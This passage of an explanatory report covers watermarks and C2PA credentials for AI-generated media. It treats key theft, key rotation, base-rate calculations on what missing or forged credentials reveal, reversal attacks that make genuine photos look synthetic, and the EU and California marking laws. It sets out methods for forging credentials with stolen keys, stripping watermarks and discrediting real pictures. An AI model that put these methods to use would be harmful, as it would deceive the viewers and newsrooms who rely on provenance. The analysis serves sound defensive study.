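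The guarantee no longer holds if the provider's complete watermarking key leaks. The key has one part for signing and another for hiding data in text. A thief with both can sign any text, and the check will attribute it to the provider and recover the thief's own wording as the "original". A thief with only the hiding part can place data in a text but cannot produce a valid signature. It would therefore make sense to keep the signing part on separate, better protected hardware, as software companies now have to do with code-signing keys.

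Leaking the model's weights has the same effect on this watermark as on a green list. The software that runs the model adds the hidden signature, so people who run a leaked copy produce unsigned text.

### Changing a watermark key

A provider can change a hosted model's watermark key at any time, because the key is only a setting in the software that chooses the words. Later answers carry the new pattern. When the watermark is built into published or leaked weights, the developer can put a new one in the next release, but existing copies will keep producing the old one.

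Text that the model wrote before a key change keeps the old key's pattern. Aremu and colleagues note that the detector must therefore test each text against every past key as well as the current one.

This makes detection only slightly harder. If a provider changes its green-list key every month for ten years, it will have used 120 keys. With a threshold of 4, about 0.4% of human texts would match at least one of them by chance, compared with 0.003% for a single key. Raising the threshold to about 5 brings the rate back down. A 200-word text then needs 81 green words instead of 75, and the example with 110 is still well above the threshold. Short or heavily edited texts are the most likely to be missed, because their watermark signal is already weak.

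Detection is harder when one of the old keys has been stolen. Suppose a thief copies a key in March, the provider finds out in June and replaces it, and a text with the old key's watermark appears in September. The provider's model may have written the text before June, or the thief may have forged it in September. If the detector still accepts the old key, it will accept the forgery, but if it rejects the old key, it can no longer detect a generated essay that a student submitted in April.

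With signed software, a backdated revocation can often separate signatures made before a theft from those made after it, but that depends on time-stamps, and a watermark records no time. The signatures of Lin and colleagues have the same limitation, since the hidden data contain only a hash and a signature. The provider needs other evidence, such as a copy of the text that a web archive saved in February, before the theft. It might also search its own records for the text, although a missing entry proves little if the user edited the answer or the provider has deleted its logs.

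Changing keys regularly still reduces the damage. If each key served for only one month, the theft of the March key casts doubt only on texts with the March pattern, and the provider can retire that key without losing the rest. But as long as the detector accepts the March key for old texts, the thief can use it to forge "March" texts years later, whereas a certificate's expiry is meant to stop a thief from using a stolen signing key.

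Lin and colleagues mention developers who use watermarks to keep their own models' output out of new training data, where wrongly excluding a few human texts does little harm. A leaked key could still serve that purpose, but it should not be the basis for accusing a student of cheating or a company of publishing dangerous instructions.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a provider has changed its watermark key. Anthropic has not disclosed how often it changes Claude's. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by asking the model to choose among the same four words after many different strings of digits. Ten versions of a published test found nothing on a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found that the model's choices varied with the digits far more than those of two related models without the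 watermark. But the model had refused 44% of the requests, more often after some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed variation of the same size. Outsiders who can hardly establish that a watermark is present are even less able to confirm that the provider has replaced a stolen key.

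## What missing and forged credentials tell a viewer

Most people who see a picture online cannot tell whether a camera maker or an AI company has lost control of a signing key. They have only the picture's credential or label, or the lack of both, to help them decide whether to believe it. How much these signals help depends largely on how many genuine pictures carry credentials, and very few do so far.

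### The value of a missing credential

Suppose that 10% of the pictures a viewer sees are fakes, meaning pictures made or altered to pass as photographs of real events. No fake has a credential, and 5% of genuine pictures do. (All figures in this calculation and the next are invented.) Out of 1,000 pictures, 100 are fake and 900 are genuine. Only 45 of the genuine pictures have a credential, which leaves 955 pictures without one, 100 of them fake. A picture without a credential therefore has a 100/955, or about 10.5%, chance of being fake. The chance was 10% before the viewer checked, so the viewer learns almost nothing from a missing credential.

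Let *f* be the share of pictures that are fake and *g* the share of genuine pictures that carry a credential. The probability that an unsigned picture is fake is

P(fake | unsigned) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*))

If 10% of pictures are fake, no fake carries a credential, and 90% of genuine pictures do, the probability that a picture without a credential is fake is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%. If 99% of genuine pictures carry one, it is about 92%. A missing credential multiplies the odds of a fake by 1/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the share of genuine pictures that carry a credential. That factor is 1.05 when *g* is 5%, 10 when it is 90%, and 100 when it is 99%, so most of the benefit comes only when almost every camera signs.

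Very few pictures carry credentials. Goedecke's *C2PA only works if everything is signed* cites figures from FotoForensics, a site where people upload pictures for analysis. The site finds credentials in about 600 of the 900,000 pictures it processes in a year, less than 0.1%, and nearly all of those 600 are AI-generated. Its users are not a typical sample, but the share is too small for that to matter much. According to Goedecke, Google's Pixel 10 was the only phone that signed photographs by default in mid-2026.

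Credentials can also be lost before a picture reaches the viewer. Goedecke notes that a signed picture loses its credential when someone sends it as a Facebook message and the recipient downloads it. The *g* in the formula is therefore the share of genuine pictures that still have a credential when the viewer sees them. If 99% of cameras signed their pictures but websites removed half of the credentials, *g* would be 49.5%, and an unsigned picture would have only an 18% chance of being fake.

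Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, distinguish three reasons a picture may have no usable credential. Its maker may never have issued one, the credential may have disappeared before the picture reached the viewer, or it may be present but no longer valid. They argue that software should report these separately, because a single "no credential" message casts suspicion on people whose cameras never signed anything.

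### The value of a credential after a key theft

In the first calculation a signed picture was always genuine. Now suppose that somebody steals a signing key and half of the fakes carry its signature, while 5% of genuine pictures are signed as before. Out of 1,000 pictures, 50 are signed fakes and 45 are signed genuine ones. A signed picture is then fake with a probability of 50/95, or about 53%. If *k* is the share of fakes that carry a forged credential, the formula is

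P(fake | signed) = *f* × *k* / (*f* × *k* + (1 − *f*) × *g*)

In this example, an unsigned picture has only a 50/905 (about 6%) probability of being fake, so a viewer who trusted signatures would do worse than one who distrusted them. The table shows how both probabilities change as more genuine pictures are signed.

| Genuine pictures with a credential | No theft: unsigned picture is fake | Theft: signed picture is fake | Theft: unsigned picture is fake |
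|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 53% | 6% |
| 50% | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 53% | 6% | 36% |
| 99% | 92% | 5% | 85% |

A thief who signs half of all fakes is an extreme case, but signing far fewer can do damage while few genuine pictures are signed. If 5% of genuine pictures are signed and the thief signs only five of the 100 fakes, there are 45 honest credentials and five forged ones. A signed picture then has a 10% chance of being fake, the same as any other picture, so the credential is worthless as evidence. At 90% adoption, the thief would have to sign 90 of the 100 fakes to have the same effect.

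Viewers can recover some of the loss if they can see who signed. If five of the 45 honest credentials came from the company whose key was stolen, then 50 of the 55 pictures under that company's name (91%) are fake, and none under other names are. Knowing the signer helps only once somebody has discovered the theft, and only if the viewer's software shows the warning, which Adobe's tool did not do for Nikon's revoked certificates.

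### Which results Microsoft considers reliable

A viewer may be able to check more than the credential. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) examines how signed credentials, hidden watermarks and fingerprints work together. A fingerprint is an approximate hash that the provider stores in a database when it makes a picture, so that it can later recognise close copies. The researchers work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA and so has an interest in the standard, but much of their report is about how the standard can fail.

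The researchers assumed favourable conditions, in which a provider generates and signs a picture on its own secure servers, adds a watermark, and keeps a copy of the credential that both the watermark and the fingerprint point to. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various errors and attacks, and rated each one.

| What the checker finds | Combinations | Confidence |
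|---|---|---|
| The attached credential is valid and matches the file | 16 | High |
| The attached credential is missing or does not match, but the watermark leads to a stored credential that does | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored credential that does not match the file | 10 | Low |
| The watermark is no help, but the fingerprint matches a stored one | 18 | Lowest |
| No signal leads anywhere | 12 | None |

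The counts don't show how often each result occurs. Young and colleagues expect most files to fall in the bottom group until credentials are more common.

Both reliable results depend on an exact match between the file and the hash in a signed credential. A watermark alone never gets a high rating, and neither does a fingerprint, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint. Compressing a picture again breaks the exact match even if the picture looks the same, as Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. A photograph that a social network has resaved would therefore usually get a low rating at best, even with its watermark intact.

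"High confidence" also means only that the file and its description have not changed since they were signed. Young and colleagues vouch for the description's accuracy only when Microsoft itself generated and signed the picture online. On a personal computer, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the credential. A forgery made with a stolen key would fall in the top row of the table as long as the certificate stayed on the trust list.

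The report recommends that checking tools show the public only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators. This would prevent many false alarms but leave most viewers with no result for most pictures. The report also suggests telling viewers how securely a picture was signed. C2PA's certificates can now reflect the security of the signing device, but C2PA had not yet published guidance on how to display this when the report appeared.

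### Making a genuine picture look fake

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look real. In one example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph opens it in an AI editor and makes a trivial change, such as filling in a patch of sky. The editor correctly records that AI modified part of the picture and adds its watermark. The attacker circulates this copy. A tool that reads only the watermark reports that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified, and viewers may conclude that the event never happened.

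No one has forged anything in this case, so better cryptography would not help. A more detailed display might help by showing a small copy of the original photograph and marking the edited area, so that viewers could see that the change was trivial. But this works only if the credential survives, and the attacker can remove it and leave the watermark.

An attacker can discredit a real photograph without altering it. They give it to an image generator and ask for a similar image, then present a detector's correct finding that the copy is AI-generated as evidence that the original is fake. Someone who has obtained a watermark key could also put an AI company's watermark directly on a real photograph.

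An attacker can also forge a credential by generating a picture, removing its credential and watermark, taking a screenshot, and signing the screenshot as a camera photograph with a key and certificate stolen from somebody's device. A careful checking tool rejects the picture if the theft is known and the tool's list of trusted signers is up to date. Otherwise it displays the false history, which viewers have more reason to believe because the tool is normally reliable.

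Many cameras store the time of capture as unsigned data that anyone can edit, so an attacker can pass off a photograph of a current event as an old one just by changing the date. Young and colleagues propose that tools ignore unsigned data altogether.

### A valid credential and a contradicting watermark

In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues tested what happens when a file's credential and watermark disagree. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and used one of Meta's tools, Pixel Seal, to hide a 256-bit message in each. They then made two signed versions of every picture:

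1. The honest version had a credential that identified an AI model as the source.
2. The misleading version had a credential that described only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the field for the type of source.

C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI made a picture, so the second, misleading credential was valid too. The researchers uploaded one of the pictures to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public Verify tool, which reported it as AI-generated with the honest credential but as edited, with no mention of AI, with the misleading one. Both versions carried the same watermark, but the tool does not check for watermarks.

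The tool did warn that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had issued it themselves. They expect that a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning, but did not test this. They also wrote the misleading record with a software library instead of exporting it from a commercial editor. A program that follows C2PA's rules should list the AI picture as an ingredient of unknown origin, which would give an attentive viewer a hint. The experiment shows that C2PA's format permits such a contradiction and that the Verify tool does not detect it, but not that ordinary photo editors produce one.

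The researchers propose checking the watermark and the credential together. Their program counts how many of the watermark's 256 bits are correct. An unmarked picture should get about half right by chance, and the program treats 75% or more as a match, a threshold about eight standard deviations above chance. If it finds a match and the credential does not disclose AI, it flags a contradiction. It classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The lowest score on any marked picture was about 90%.

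The perfect score depends on the researchers knowing which watermark to look for and on nobody trying to remove it. An attacker who removed the mark would leave a valid credential with nothing to contradict it, which Nemecek and colleagues consider the more dangerous case.

Their program also labels every such contradiction an "authenticated fake", which goes too far, because a forger who put an AI watermark on a genuine photograph and then signed the result would trigger the same label. The two signals cannot both be right, but the conflict alone does not show which one is wrong. Jia and colleagues recommend recording a conflict as a separate result for a person to investigate, instead of accepting the stronger signal. The conflict is still a useful warning for a newsroom, since neither signal alone would have prompted anyone to look further.

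### How people read labels, and the liar's dividend

Without such help, people are poor at judging whether a picture is real. Jia and colleagues cite research in which viewers did little better than chance at telling computer-generated faces from real ones, and sometimes found the generated faces more trustworthy.

Labels can also mislead viewers. Jia and colleagues report that a provenance label may draw attention to a picture's source but also lead viewers to mistake a credible record for proof that the content is true. The label's wording, its position and the way missing credentials are handled all influence this. Young and colleagues worry that visible AI marks, which anyone can copy or erase, may discourage people from consulting the more reliable signed record. A forger can also paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture that has no credential.

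Sites also differ in what they show viewers. Young and colleagues compared how several platforms treated one AI-generated picture with a credential from Microsoft's design tool. LinkedIn displayed the credential icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the AI label appeared after the uploader had chosen to add it. On those sites, a missing label may mean only that the uploader did not add one.

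Young and colleagues expect people to grow more sceptical of unsigned pictures as credentials spread. They call for research into how viewers respond to a mixture of signed and unsigned content, which will persist for the foreseeable future. The first calculation suggests that scepticism should rise very slowly at first. If viewers start assuming that pictures without credentials are probably fake when 5% of genuine pictures are signed, they will be wrong about nine unsigned pictures in ten.

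That mistake helps people who have something to hide. The "liar's dividend" is researchers' term for the advantage people gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake just because convincing fakes exist. Young and colleagues list it among 14 risks and note that people increasingly use AI detection results to dismiss authentic content. They cite Mahsa Alimardani's January 2026 article in The Atlantic, "How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran".

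Wider signing reduces the liar's dividend for some people and increases it for others. When 99% of genuine pictures are signed, the 1,000 pictures in the example include 100 fakes and nine genuine unsigned pictures. An official accused of ordering a beating could correctly say that most unsigned pictures are fake. But the nine may include a protester's picture of the beating, taken on an old phone that cannot sign images. Young and colleagues single out recordings of human rights abuses as a case where formal provenance tools may be unavailable and viewers need other evidence.

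A stolen key also makes it easier for a liar to dismiss a genuine signed picture as fake. After the theft in the second calculation, the subject of a genuine signed photograph can say that forgers have the same key and could have made it. Even a photographer who did nothing wrong may be unable to rebut this without a trusted time-stamp from before the theft.

### What the marking laws require

Several governments now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, which offer an AI system under their own name, to put a machine-readable mark on generated pictures, sound, video and text so that they can be detected as artificial. Deployers, which use an AI system professionally, must tell people when a picture or video is a deepfake and must label some AI-written text on matters of public interest. According to the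 European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, source code and very short sequences of characters need no mark.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a regulation amending the Act had come into force on 27 July. The amendment gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). That period has ended, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

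In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how companies can comply with the Act. Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains that the Commission has not found any single technique that meets the Act's standards, so the code generally asks for several layers, such as a signed credential and a watermark. Plain text that can't carry metadata needs only one layer. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* adds that the final code made forensic detection optional because the technology is not mature enough, and set a deadline of 2 February 2027 for making different companies' marks work together. Signing the code does not guarantee compliance, but companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means.

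California's AI Transparency Act goes further in some respects, because it also covers platforms and cameras. Young and colleagues set out its timetable as it stood in January 2026, when amendments were still under way:

- From August 2026, providers of generative AI must put a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users a visible one, and give the public a free-standing way to detect content from their systems.
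- From January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, keep it where technically feasible, and show it to users.
- Also from January 2027, sites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosures.
- From January 2028, makers of new cameras and recorders sold in the state must give users the option of adding provenance data.

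The disclosures must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that novices can already remove visible marks and experts can remove the best hidden ones. They also fear that platforms will satisfy the display rule by showing unsigned camera data, which would help an attacker who changes a date.

### Leaked generators and the law

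These laws rely on companies that regulators can identify. But someone could download a leaked image generator, run it at home without its watermarking software, and post a fake photograph of a politician.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to mark the output of the AI systems it offers, but the developer never offered the leaked copy. The article applies to AI systems and not to models as such, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so weights alone fall outside it. The European Commission only encourages developers to build marks into their models. Under its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself create duties for a foreign company that never put its system on the EU market. The guidelines are not binding, and they leave authorities free to treat the output itself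 as non-compliant.

The person at home may have no duty either, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use. Someone who uses the generator professionally must label a deepfake, but a person who wants to deceive is unlikely to do so. The platform that carries the picture is not a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks, but this picture has none to preserve.

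The law does apply to anyone who turns the leaked model into a service. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies an existing system and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider, with the same marking duty as the original developer. California's rule for hosting sites could keep unmarked generators off large public sites, but it would do little about files that people share directly, as they shared LLaMA over BitTorrent.

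Marking laws still change how likely an unmarked picture is to be fake. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 pictures are fake, and that the laws lead to detectable marks on 80 of the fakes. An unmarked picture then has a 20/920, or about 2%, chance of being fake. But the remaining 20 fakes come disproportionately from people who chose a generator without marks or removed the marks, and those people are the most likely to be trying to deceive. For a sensational picture from an unknown account, 2% would be far too low an estimate.

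An AI detector can examine output from a leaked copy because it looks for traces of generation instead of a deliberate mark. The meaning of its result depends on how common fakes are, as does the meaning of a missing credential. Jia and colleagues give the example of a detector that catches 90% of synthetic pictures and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 1% of all pictures are synthetic, only about 48% of the pictures it flags are synthetic. Detectors also struggle with pictures that someone has photographed or scanned again. In one benchmark, several established methods caught between 0.1% and 46.3% of such fakes. Young and colleagues write that the best detectors may do the most harm when they fail, because people trust them most.

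### The case for signing genuine pictures

A signed picture can be good evidence at any level of adoption. In the first calculation, a signed picture was always genuine, whether 5% or 99% of genuine pictures carried a credential. A news agency that signs its photographs gives editors a way to check them now, even if nobody else signs, as long as its key is safe and the editors have the original file. Goedecke concludes that credentials will not be useful until every camera adds them by default and every social network keeps them, but he is right only about missing credentials.

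Signing genuine pictures also doesn't require forgers' cooperation. Marks on AI pictures fail when someone uses a leaked generator, but a photographer's signature doesn't depend on which generators other people run. Young and colleagues regard a signature on the original as the only dependable protection against claims that a real picture is fake. In the AI-editor attack, a photographer with a signed, time-stamped original can show that it existed before the doctored copy. Young and colleagues suggest a shared store of credentials so that others could find the original record too.

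Wider signing would also limit the damage from a stolen key. In the table above, after the same theft, 53% of signed pictures are fake when few people sign, compared with 6% when nearly everyone does. The early years are the riskiest because there are few genuine credentials relative to forged ones.

Goedecke estimates that a credential adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is expensive for a large social network. A signature could also help someone trace a whistleblower. Goedecke notes that people can remove credentials before publishing, and thinks that proving a picture's origin would help whistleblowers on balance. That may be true for whistleblowers who can safely reveal their identity, but those who must remove the credential to protect themselves also lose the proof.

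People who cannot sign their pictures would suffer most, because their genuine pictures look more suspicious as everyone else's gain credentials. Young and colleagues therefore want secure signing to be widely available on ordinary devices, including where internet access is poor, and want viewers to learn that a missing credential does not discredit a picture. Newsrooms would still need to check unsigned pictures in other ways, such as tracing the source and comparing the scene with the claimed place and time.
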